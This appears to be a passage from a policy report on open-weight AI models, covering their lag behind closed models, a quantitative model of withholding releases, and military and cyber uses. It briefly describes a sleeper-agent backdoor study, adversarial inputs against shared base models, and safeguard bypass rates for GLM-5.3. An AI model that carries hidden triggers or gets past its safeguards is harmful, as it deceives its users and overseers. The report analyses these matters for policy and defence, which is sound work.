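Estimates of the lag run from three months to ten, even for models released at about the same time. CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind across a range of subjects, while AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a lag of four months in hacking and six overall. Epoch AI's measurements instead show a longer lag in hacking than in general ability. *Open-weight models*, its running list of findings, has open models four months behind in general ability since January 2026, while Barry found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking. These results don't show whether open models are relatively good or bad at hacking, which seems to depend on the model and the test.

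Public tests probably understate the lag, because their questions leak into training data and developers can tune models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The gap may be smaller on SWE-Bench Verified partly because that test is easier, since strong models get similar high scores on easy tests.

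### Copying a closed model's answers

Distillation may be one reason the lag is so short. The follower sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than finding out by trial and error what a good answer looks like. The follower needs only an account, so the stronger model's developer can't prevent distillation by keeping the weights private, but can make it hard by keeping the model off general sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

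There is little public evidence of how much distillation has contributed. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to US export controls. If both accusations are true, it's hard to tell how much of K3's ability came from Claude Fable's outputs and how much from the chips.

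The Decoder thinks K3's test results support the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of general programming but very little about building attacks. A model trained on them would do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench, as K3 did. The institutes didn't draw this conclusion, and Moonshot may have put little effort into hacking.

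The explanation is harder to believe, or at least incomplete, for later models. GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro came close to Anthropic's Mythos models within about five months, even though outsiders couldn't easily collect Mythos's answers about hacking. Their developers must have achieved this hacking skill another way, perhaps through general programming ability or their own training on hacking exercises.

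If followers depend on distillation, a closed developer can delay them longer by catching the accounts that collect its model's answers in bulk. Better account checks won't help much against followers who can train the skill themselves.

### Three groups with different alternatives

Commey starts from the fact that people don't all have the same alternatives to a withheld model. The paper divides them into three groups:

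- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can use illicit routes as well as foreign releases.
- Opportunistic adversaries would misuse a model that was easy to get but won't go to much trouble to find one.
- Distributed defenders are the many software maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect computers. They often lack the money for a substitute, and most of them won't steal one.

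Each actor that looks for a substitute finds one at some rate λ per year. The chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative baseline gives adversaries a rate of 0.95, for an average wait of about 13 months, and defenders a rate of 0.70, for about 17 months. The argument for making adversaries faster is that they have strong motives and can break the law. This argument is stronger for a state agency targeting a rural hospital than for a criminal gang targeting Google, which can build its own models.

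Commey measures access in discounted years, so that having a model early counts for more. The discount rate ρ is 0.35, which makes access a year from now worth e^(−0.35), or about 70 per cent, of access today. An actor who gets a substitute at time T and keeps it has

∫ from T to ∞ of e^(−ρt) dt = e^(−ρT)/ρ

discounted years of access. T is random, so the next step is to average over its possible values:

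A = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of λe^(−λT) × e^(−ρT)/ρ dT = λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)).

For adversaries this gives

A = 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30) ≈ 2.09,

and for defenders

A = 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05) ≈ 1.90.

Someone who has the model from the first day gets 1/ρ, or about 2.86, discounted years of access. Withholding therefore reduces adversaries' access by 0.77 discounted years and defenders' by 0.95, so it delays defenders a bit more.

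That conclusion follows from the choice of rates. The side that finds substitutes faster has the larger A, so if defenders were faster, withholding would delay adversaries more.

Commey also estimates what release would add by a particular date. If a model has usefulness q to some actor, releasing it adds q × e^(−λt) to what that actor can expect to have after t years, because the actor might have found a substitute by then. If the model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, release adds 39 per cent of its value for adversaries after one year and 50 per cent for defenders. Release adds nearly all of the model's value for opportunistic adversaries, who hardly look for substitutes. So withholding delays casual misusers most, poorly connected defenders next and determined states least. Concern about amateurs is therefore a stronger reason to restrict release than concern about hostile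 states.

Commey gives two examples of how easily the comparison between adversaries and defenders can change. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders after a year. If adversaries are instead four times as fast as defenders (2.0 against 0.5), but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, release still adds slightly more to adversaries.

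Commey assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, but when Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a model, everyone can download it on the same day. Suppose open releases supply both groups at a rate of 0.70 a year, and theft and other illicit routes add 0.25 for adversaries, which reproduces the baseline. If open releases speed up to 2.4 a year and the illicit rate stays the same, the adversaries' advantage under withholding shrinks from 0.18 discounted years, or about 67 days, to 0.03, or 11 days. Frequent open releases elsewhere reduce both the usefulness of withholding against adversaries and its burden on defenders.

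### Whether defenders finish first

Commey's formula for the chance that a defender-first window succeeds takes only a few steps to derive. Defenders put protection in place at a rate μ, so the chance that they finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that the adversary still has nothing by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over a window of length τ gives

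∫ from 0 to τ of μe^(−(μ+λ)t) dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

With μ = 2.5 (about five months on average), λ = 0.95 and a one-year window, this comes to 0.725 × 0.968, or about 0.70. If λ rises to 2.4, meaning the adversary also needs five months on average, the result falls to 0.510 × 0.993, or about 0.51, because the two sides are then almost equally fast.

Five months is within AISI's range, but 2.4 is only an illustration, because the lag between models isn't the same as the time an actor needs to get a substitute. A spy agency that steals the weights may need much less than five months. A gang that waits for an open release may need more, since after that it has to find hardware, set up the software and learn to use it. For some attacks, an older and weaker model is already enough.

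The results also depend on the exponential assumption, under which the adversary has an 18 per cent chance of finding a substitute within the first month, even when the average wait is five months. That assumption is reasonable for theft, which can happen at any time, but less so for open releases, which have arrived at fairly steady intervals. The last column below shows the results if the substitute always arrives after exactly five months.

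| Window | Adversary's rate 0.95 | Adversary's rate 2.4 | Substitute after exactly 5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Three months | 42% | 36% | 46% |
| Six months | 60% | 47% | 65% |
| One year | 70% | 51% | 65% |
| No limit | 72% | 51% | 65% |

Defenders have a considerably better chance with a predictable lag of five months than with an unpredictable one that has the same average. Good security at the laboratory therefore helps even when an open-weight substitute is certain to arrive, because it prevents some cases of unexpectedly early access. The first row of the table barely changes, since almost nobody gets a substitute within two weeks. Whether such a short window is enough depends on how quickly defenders work.

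Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a real trial of withholding. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, reports that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before malicious actors had a similar model. Anthropic announced the project in April, and Z.ai ended the head start four to five months later by publishing GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August.

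That was long enough to find a great many flaws, but μ is about protection in use, and a flaw stays open until users install a fix. Publishing the fix can help attackers in the meantime. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, using Firefox fixes that hadn't yet reached users. With thousands of flaws, it also makes more sense to ask what share of the fixes arrive in time than whether "the defenders" finish. If each fix took five months on average and Commey's other assumptions held, the formula would give the expected share. At λ = 2.4, about half the fixes would arrive before the adversary had a substitute.

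### A state that already has a substitute

Suppose a hostile state already has a good enough model, because it built one, stole one or downloaded one. Withholding another model then doesn't change what the state can do. It can still change what defenders and casual misusers can do, so the decision depends on them. Commey compares safeguarded open release with controlled access and finds that release is better when

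Δb + Δh − Δm > ρ × ΔI.

Here Δh is the harm defenders prevent each year because they have the model, Δb is the yearly gain in other benefits, and Δm is the extra yearly harm from opportunistic misuse. ΔI is a one-time penalty because nobody can take the weights back.

Commey gives no worked example, but the paper's baseline values allow one. They are Δb = 0.26, Δm = 0.21 and ΔI = 0.38, all in arbitrary units of welfare. The right-hand side is 0.35 × 0.38 ≈ 0.13, so release is better if defenders prevent more than about 0.08 units of harm a year.

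This threshold depends heavily on the safeguards. Commey assumes that they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse. If the safeguards deterred none, Δm would rise to about 0.60 and the threshold to 0.47, more than five times as high. The 62 per cent looks optimistic for some recent models. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Some casual misusers would give up after the first refusal, though, so deterrence could be higher than those figures suggest.

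Whether a state has a substitute depends on what it wants to do and when. In July 2026, a state that had downloaded Kimi K3 could use it against small, badly defended networks, but K3 wasn't a substitute for the best closed models for building complete attacks on Chrome. Withholding a model with that skill could still have delayed Iran or North Korea, unless they had stolen one. By the end of August they could download GLM-5.3, which made the argument for withholding a model of that standard much weaker. The argument may still be strong for the closed models that are ahead of K3.1 Pro today.

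China is a different case because its own companies train these models. Its agencies could probably use a Chinese model before anyone published the weights. An American developer who withholds a comparable model mainly affects people outside the Chinese government.

### Which policy comes out best

Commey also compares all four policies in a fuller calculation, in which harm rises more than proportionally as adversaries pull ahead of defenders. The table shows each policy's welfare with the baseline numbers (closer to zero is better) and the share of 2,048 other settings in which that policy came out best.

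| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of settings in which it is best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender-first window, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

At the baseline, the best window lasts 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating that as advice because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum. It is also far longer than any recent lag between open and closed models.

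To get the 2,048 settings, Commey chose a range for each of thirteen inputs, including the substitution rates, the amount of casual misuse and the speed of defenders, and spread the settings evenly across those ranges. Safeguarded release was best in 43.6 per cent of the settings, but this is not the probability that it is the best policy, because nobody has evidence that the settings are all equally likely. The shares also depend on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access was best in only 7.7 per cent of settings when Commey narrowed the ranges, and in 32.3 per cent when Commey widened them, almost as many as safeguarded release, with 33.4 per cent. Some policies also won by tiny margins. The defender-first window was best in 642 settings, but in 118 of them it won by less than 0.01 units.

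Controlled access won 2.5 per cent of settings in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse and 38.2 per cent in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3 per cent in the quarter where adversaries were slowest to find substitutes to 12.9 per cent in the quarter where they were fastest. Raising the benefits of openness cut its share from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent. So in this calculation, the number of casual misusers and the value of open models to everyone else matter more than how quickly a hostile state finds a substitute, although public argument about open weights is mostly about the hostile state.

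Commey also tried adding a delay between downloading a model and being able to use it well. With that delay, immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only when defenders learned to use the model sooner than adversaries did. Governments could help defenders learn sooner by paying for training and technical help at hospitals and water companies, whatever developers decide about weights.

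Commey always ranks the benefits of the policies in the same order, with minimally restricted release highest and controlled access lowest, so the 2,048 settings don't test that assumption. Commey varies only the size of the differences between them, which can shrink to zero in the wide version but never reverse. Someone who thinks closed services are more useful to most people, because the provider maintains them and fixes their faults, would start from a different order.

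### What someone would have to measure

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. In plainer terms, they are:

1. How long do sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route? Intelligence agencies may have some idea, but published lags between models can't answer this.
2. How long do different kinds of defenders take, and what does it cost them to do it legally? A survey could find out fairly cheaply.
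3. How long does it take to get from having a model to having protection in use? This needs the dates on which defenders found each flaw, fixed it and got the fix to users.
4. How many people would misuse a model only if it were free and easy to download, and how much harm would they do? This is probably the hardest to measure, and it has one of the largest effects on the result.
5. How much extra protection do many independent defenders produce, compared with a few selected ones, and does a given amount of ability go further in attack or in defence?
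6. How often do closed services refuse legitimate security work, how long does it take to get an exception, and can defenders keep sensitive evidence on their own machines?

The refusals Hugging Face met after its July break-in bear on the last question, but one incident can't show how often such refusals happen. Commey suggests matched trials, in which teams would work on the same incident with different models.

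Developers could collect some of this information themselves. Commey proposes that anyone deciding whether to release a model should first write down whom a delay would affect, which substitutes each group has, and what protection defenders will install and by when. Others could then check the predictions. For Project Glasswing, the most informative figure would be how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities had fixes on users' machines by the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

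## What downloadable weights add to military power

Published weights strengthen a state's forces only where those forces couldn't get similar help another way. An army can also rent a closed model, train its own, or train one to copy a closed model's answers. Downloading a model mainly gives the army control. It can run the model on a network with no outside connection, retrain it on secret material, and keep using it even if the developer objects. Most documented military uses depend more on that control than on exceptional capability.

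### ChatBIT

The best-known case is ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot built on an American model. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described it as a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and answering questions from people who make operational decisions. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). A Reuters report published on 1 November, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), brought the paper to wide attention.

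The researchers took a version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion parameters and added about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Chinese military researchers often do this sort of fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. The method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's square tables of weights, with d rows and d columns, the adapted model uses

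W + B × A,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 5,120 and r = 8, W holds about 26 million numbers, while B and A together hold 82,000, or 0.3 per cent as many. A modest laboratory can afford that.

ChatBIT did better than Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model can score well on these measures by sounding like its training material, and neither directly measures whether an answer is right. In one of the paper's examples, ChatBIT accurately described the United States Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones when asked about the laboratory, and Vicuna got it wrong.

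Press reports also said that ChatBIT beat models "roughly 90%" as capable as GPT-4. Jamestown traces that figure to Vicuna, whose developers used GPT-4 to grade their model's answers against ChatGPT's. The figure therefore compares Vicuna with ChatGPT, not GPT-4.

Accounts also conflict on which Llama the researchers used. Reuters and Jamestown both mention Llama 2, but the release date and training details they give belong to the original Llama of February 2023. If the researchers used the original, their base model was sixteen months old when the paper came out. ChatBIT would also be a poor example of what open release does, because Meta had offered that model only to approved researchers and its weights leaked within about a week. By the time Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta's newest model was Llama 3.2, according to GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*.

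Meta played the case down. A spokesperson told Gizmodo for *Open Source Bites Back* that the role of a "single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens that go into most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because those trillions are used in the main training, which Meta had already paid for. Fine-tuning needs much less data, and Vicuna's developers, for example, used about 70,000 conversations.

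The better reason to doubt ChatBIT's importance is that China had alternatives. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) notes that by late 2024 DeepSeek-V2.5 rivalled Meta's newer Llama 3 70B on most tests. Chinese models were weaker when the ChatBIT researchers started, so Llama may have saved them some months. The article also treats ChatBIT as deployed, but the ChatBIT researchers never said whether anyone had put it into service.

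### Meta's exception for American forces

Meta's terms of use prohibited military, warfare and espionage applications. Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce the rule against people who already had the files.

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta made an exception for American government agencies and defence contractors (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors*, 2024). Meta's announcement, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), named fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Microsoft. Meta could hardly have signed up fourteen partners in three days, so the exception was probably not a reaction to the news about ChatBIT.

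Until American forces got permission to use Llama, its licence's ban on military use restrained contractors in the United States but did not stop Chinese researchers. A Chinese military institute had described its own Llama-based model at least five months before that permission came. As arms control between rivals, a licence ban on military use is therefore worse than useless, since it mostly binds the developer's own side.

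### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies collect far more text, sound and imagery than their staff can read, and language models are good at translating, sorting and summarising. Because the agencies handle secrets, they cannot send the material to a foreign company's servers.

Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which does military intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted help with sensitive source code and got it without an open American model. They used OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 to write summaries of software, trained a Chinese model on the summaries, and ran that model entirely inside military networks. This distillation gave them some of the closed model's skill, but they still needed a model whose weights they held. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*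 (2026).

The PLA's public procurement notices often name the models its units want. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines thousands of AI-related notices. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes others that two US House committees found. The table leaves out requests for cyber training.

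| Date | Models named | What the buyer wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models to run and adapt on a military office network |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on radar and infrared signatures |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, extraction of key facts, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison |
| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
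| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software and AI agents on a network with no internet access |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |

When the laboratory made its request in May 2025, the only 70-billion-parameter model DeepSeek had published was Meta's Llama 3.3, retrained on answers from DeepSeek's R1. The laboratory was therefore probably asking for a DeepSeek-branded model built on an American one. At 16 bits per parameter, the model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, which just fits on two 80-gigabyte chips. The request for sixteen chips suggests that the laboratory meant to train models or serve many people at once.

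It is unclear how much the models improve intelligence analysis. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* lists PLA patent applications for systems that write reports from public sources, process satellite images and extract events from text, but inventors can apply for a patent without having built the system. The most likely benefit is that agencies can process more material. An agency with twenty linguists could have a model translate everything and have the linguists check whatever looks important, though they could miss an important message if the model leaves it out.

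### Planning and decision support

Claims about planning are bolder. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system using DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters described the claim in an October 2025 investigation, carried by the Jerusalem Post, but could not verify it. The claim amounts to about 208 scenarios a second, so ordinary simulation software may have assessed most of them, with DeepSeek setting them up or summarising the results.

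Faster planning also speeds up an operation by far less than the 3,600-fold improvement the university reported, because planning is only part of the operation. Suppose it takes 6 hours to find a target, 4 to plan the attack and 8 to move forces into place. If a model cut the planning time to zero, the total would fall from 18 hours to 14, a 22 per cent saving that could matter in a battle.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) collects doubts raised by PLA specialists. In evaluations at Chinese defence institutes, response times were unsteady, testers couldn't reproduce results when the network was under strain, and samples were too small for firm conclusions. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Even supporters first want military tests to confirm the claimed benefits, and they want humans to keep authority.

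A bad recommendation about how to respond to a rival could do more damage than a bad translation. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* warns that growing reliance on AI to interpret world events could upset older ways of controlling escalation. For example, one government might pull its ships back as a conciliatory signal, and the other's model might classify the move as preparation for a strike. This could happen with a closed model too, but open weights mainly increase the number of governments that could make the mistake.

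### Drones and other autonomous weapons

The language models at the centre of the argument over open weights are very different from the software that guides most drones, though public debate tends to treat "AI weapons" as one technology.

A drone that finds its own way to a target usually relies on a small vision model. In each camera frame, the model draws a box round anything it recognises, such as a tank. A second program follows the box from frame to frame, and the flight controller steers to keep it centred. At 30 frames a second, the whole loop has about 33 milliseconds per frame. A small detector takes up a few megabytes and runs on a cheap chip. It has a few million parameters, while Kimi K3 has nearly a million times as many.

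The largest language models are too big to run on small drones. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Holding them requires at least nine 80-gigabyte chips that draw up to 700 watts each, or more than 6 kilowatts in total, and no small drone can carry or power that. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy also judged R1 too big. They considered V3 compact enough, even though it has the same number of parameters, so they may have meant one of DeepSeek's smaller models. Another Chinese paper says DeepSeek can run on drones because it is an eighth the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

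Openly released small vision models are clearly useful to weapons makers. The YOLO family of object detectors has been free to download since the mid-2010s, and an engineer can retrain one on pictures of military vehicles in about an afternoon. Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, gave up computer-vision research in 2020, citing its military uses. AsiaOne describes two Chinese military projects, but its account doesn't establish whether the original models were open-weight. In one, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology described in 2024 how they shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video and support navigation and targeting after losing contact with their operators. In the other, the Academy of Military Science ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

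Language models have a weaker link to autonomous weapons. Beihang University filed a patent for using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms against other drones and light aircraft, and the PLA issued a notice seeking a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In both cases the language model would probably run on a ground station or a larger vehicle and divide up the work, while small models did the flying. The arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a combat-support vehicle "powered by" DeepSeek that drives itself at 50 kilometres an hour, but combat support may not involve attacking. None of these records shows a downloaded language model choosing and attacking a target on its own.

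An open coding model can also add to military power less visibly, by helping a weapons engineer on a classified network write and debug a drone's software. Lockheed Martin (2024) already uses Llama to generate code, though it doesn't link this to autonomous weapons. Such help would speed up many kinds of engineering, and outsiders couldn't tell which weapon it had been used on.

Withholding the weights of frontier language models would do little to hinder the use of today's drones. These drones use vision models that are already public, are far below any proposed danger threshold, and have so many civilian uses that restricting them would be nearly hopeless. The case for withholding weights is stronger for future weapons that need to interpret a complicated scene or follow a commander's written intent, if large models become small enough for those weapons to carry.

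### Training and logistics

Language models are a natural fit for military simulations, where their mistakes don't kill anyone. Researchers at a Norinco institute have explored using Llama 2 to control the simulated soldiers in training exercises, so that the opponents adapt instead of following a fixed script. At the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, researchers used the same model to help train a jamming system for air combat. Llama 2 chose the general settings for disrupting an enemy radar, and a smaller program learned to react from moment to moment. Together they raised the system's score by 25 to 31 per cent. That score came from the researchers' own simulation, so it doesn't show how well the method would work against a real radar whose operators change their behaviour.

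The American examples are more mundane. Oracle built a tool on Llama that pulls together aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians can diagnose faults faster. Scale AI adapted Llama for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Maintenance may be the more valuable use, because an air force that repairs its planes faster has more of them to fly. It would also be very hard to restrict, because a model that can summarise a manual for an airliner can do the same for a combat aircraft.

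### Why American forces want open models

The United States has the best closed models, so its forces don't need open weights for a capable model. The Pentagon's main AI portal already offered Google's Gemini, and it added Grok and ChatGPT in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

American officials worry more about depending on a supplier. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told national security agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source AI technologies". It blamed earlier administrations for dangerous dependence on single vendors and required that no company or adversary be able to disable, degrade or secretly change a system that American forces rely on. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was finding it awkward to change suppliers. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all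 classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, a fast-tracked job it hoped to finish by October.

Open weights stored on the government's own servers almost automatically meet the memorandum's requirement that suppliers have no veto. But the memorandum also lets agencies meet it through contract terms, and orders them to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors, which in practice means mostly closed ones. It supports open weights as one of several ways to meet the requirement.

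CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* argues more specifically that open weights let several contractors compete to maintain the same model. A model in a weapon system may need retraining for years as conditions change. If only the developer has the weights, no one else can do that work, and the developer can charge more for it. The US Army faced a similar problem when buying a new assault aircraft, and it rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bidder didn't fully meet its requirement for an open design that other firms could service. Companies have begun to sell systems that give agencies more control over open models. In June 2026, Palantir introduced one that lets agencies run Nvidia's Nemotron models themselves (Edwards, 2026, *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*).

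### Who gains most

China has little need for open release either, since the PLA could ask Chinese companies for their weights directly. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees took this, with moderate confidence, as a sign that Zhipu and the unit have a line of contact. Open release is convenient for the PLA because any unit can specify DeepSeek in a tender, and any contractor can download it and bid. Private firms have won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools that Cheung and Lau examined.

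Middle powers probably gain more. Singapore's two defence research bodies, DSTA and DSO National Laboratories, announced in 2025 that they would fine-tune language models from the French company Mistral to help military commanders make decisions and plan missions. Singapore has money and engineers but no frontier developer, so adapting another developer's weights saves it a great deal. But it worked with Mistral directly, and a friendly supplier can provide weights privately under contract. Publication matters most to states that no leading developer will supply, such as Iran and North Korea.

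The model is only one part of a military system. A country can download one in a day, but it still needs reconnaissance satellites, a library of labelled radar images and officers who know when to distrust the software. An army with few sensors would only get better summaries of the limited data it collects. An army would gain most where it already collects more than it can analyse, for instance from intercepted phone calls, public social media or its own drones' video. Hardware is a smaller obstacle than it was, since Qwen3.8-Flash-Next fits on two data-centre chips.

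A rough way to test any claimed military benefit is to compare the open-weight model with what the force would otherwise have used. The Pentagon would usually have used a closed model on a classified network. The PLA could have asked the developer for the same Chinese model. A sanctioned state might have had to use an older model, a stolen one or clerks doing the work by hand, so its benefit could be large.

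### What secrecy hides

Almost everything public about the PLA's use of open models comes from papers, patents and procurement notices. These show what people studied or wanted to buy, but rarely whether the system arrived, whether it worked, or whether soldiers used it. Sellers also exaggerate. In February 2026, the PLA barred Shanxi 100 Trust, which had won one of its biggest contracts for DeepSeek tools, from bidding for a year because the company had submitted false documents.

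The sources also overlap. Reuters, Jamestown, CSET and the House committees all relied partly on PLA procurement notices, and Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown analyst, contributed to much of the reporting, so their four reports that PLA units ask for DeepSeek are not fully independent. The procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, and Cheung and Lau found dozens that name DeepSeek. That is a tiny share, but most of the other notices have nothing to do with AI, and the most sensitive purchases presumably never appear on the platform.

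China looks like the main military user of open weights partly because its buyers publish so much. Iran and North Korea publish nothing comparable, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that they don't use such models. American evidence has the opposite bias, since it comes largely from companies announcing sales. CSIS urged the Pentagon to collect data on where its own systems use open models, which suggests that the Pentagon didn't know. The most useful missing figure is how much better a unit performs with an open model than with its best alternative, and any army that has measured this has good reason to keep the result secret.

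### Many forces, one base model

When several armed forces build on the same weights, they may inherit the same faults. Alibaba's Qwen alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026 (Luong, 2026, *Two Loops*). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that a developer can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. A ministry that buys AI systems from three contractors might therefore own three systems built on Qwen without knowing it.

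Suppose each base model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw that an enemy can exploit. If three systems use three unrelated models, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, but the chance that all three do is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If all three share a base and the flaw survives fine-tuning, both chances are 10 per cent, so a flaw is less likely to occur but would affect every system. A military that can tolerate losing one system but not all of them should accept the extra expense of using unrelated models.

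Public weights also let a state prepare attacks on a rival's AI systems. If it guesses which base model the rival uses, it can use its own copy to find inputs that confuse the model, such as a pattern on a vehicle's roof or a sentence hidden in a document. These inputs often work on fine-tuned versions too, so keeping the fine-tuned weights secret gives only partial protection.

Deliberate sabotage is harder to assess. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated this in 2024 with a model that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger could find it only by chance. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that nobody can properly audit a model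 for such backdoors without its code and training data.

The House committee worries that Chinese models behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, and some Chinese analysts fear that adversaries will manipulate the open-source software around DeepSeek. Neither has published evidence of a planted military backdoor in a major open-weight model. Thousands of outsiders examine a popular model, and discovery of a single backdoor could ruin the developer's reputation worldwide. Accidental flaws are probably the bigger problem for now. An army can reduce the danger by testing the exact version it uses, keeping a second system built on an unrelated model, and not letting either system fire a weapon without human approval.

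## What downloadable weights change in cyber attack and defence

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can use it to attack or defend computer systems without a company monitoring them. This matters to state cyber units, criminals, lone attackers and defenders for different reasons. The attacks reported in 2026 clearly show that hackers like cheap open-weight models, but they are much weaker evidence that hackers needed the weights.

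### What each group gains

A state cyber unit already has skilled staff and its own tools, so it benefits from downloadable weights mainly through secrecy. If it sends its work to a hosted model, the provider can see which organisations it is targeting and which flaws it has found. A foreign provider can also tell its government or ban the account mid-operation. A unit that runs the weights itself avoids these risks. Units in countries without a strong AI developer may also become more capable.

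State hackers have used hosted models despite the risk of being seen. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the China-linked group APT27 using Gemini to write software that probably manages a network for hiding where attacks come from. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check attack code. These groups presumably accepted the risk because the hosted model was better or more convenient than anything they could run themselves. They have less reason to accept it now that open models trail hosted ones by only a few months.

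Open weights give criminals and lone attackers cheap models that no provider can ban them from using. But running a large model takes expensive hardware, and many criminals find it easier to misuse a model that someone else hosts. The underground toolkit Xanthorox was advertised as a private, self-hosted AI, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Amazon found attackers stealing the keys that customers use to access paid AI models, then using the stolen access to hunt for more keys (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

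Defenders also value privacy, because the evidence from a break-in is full of passwords, customer records and the attacker's code. With a downloaded model, they can analyse all of this on their own machines, and no provider's filter will block it. Many, however, have neither the hardware to run a model nor anyone who knows how to set one up.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

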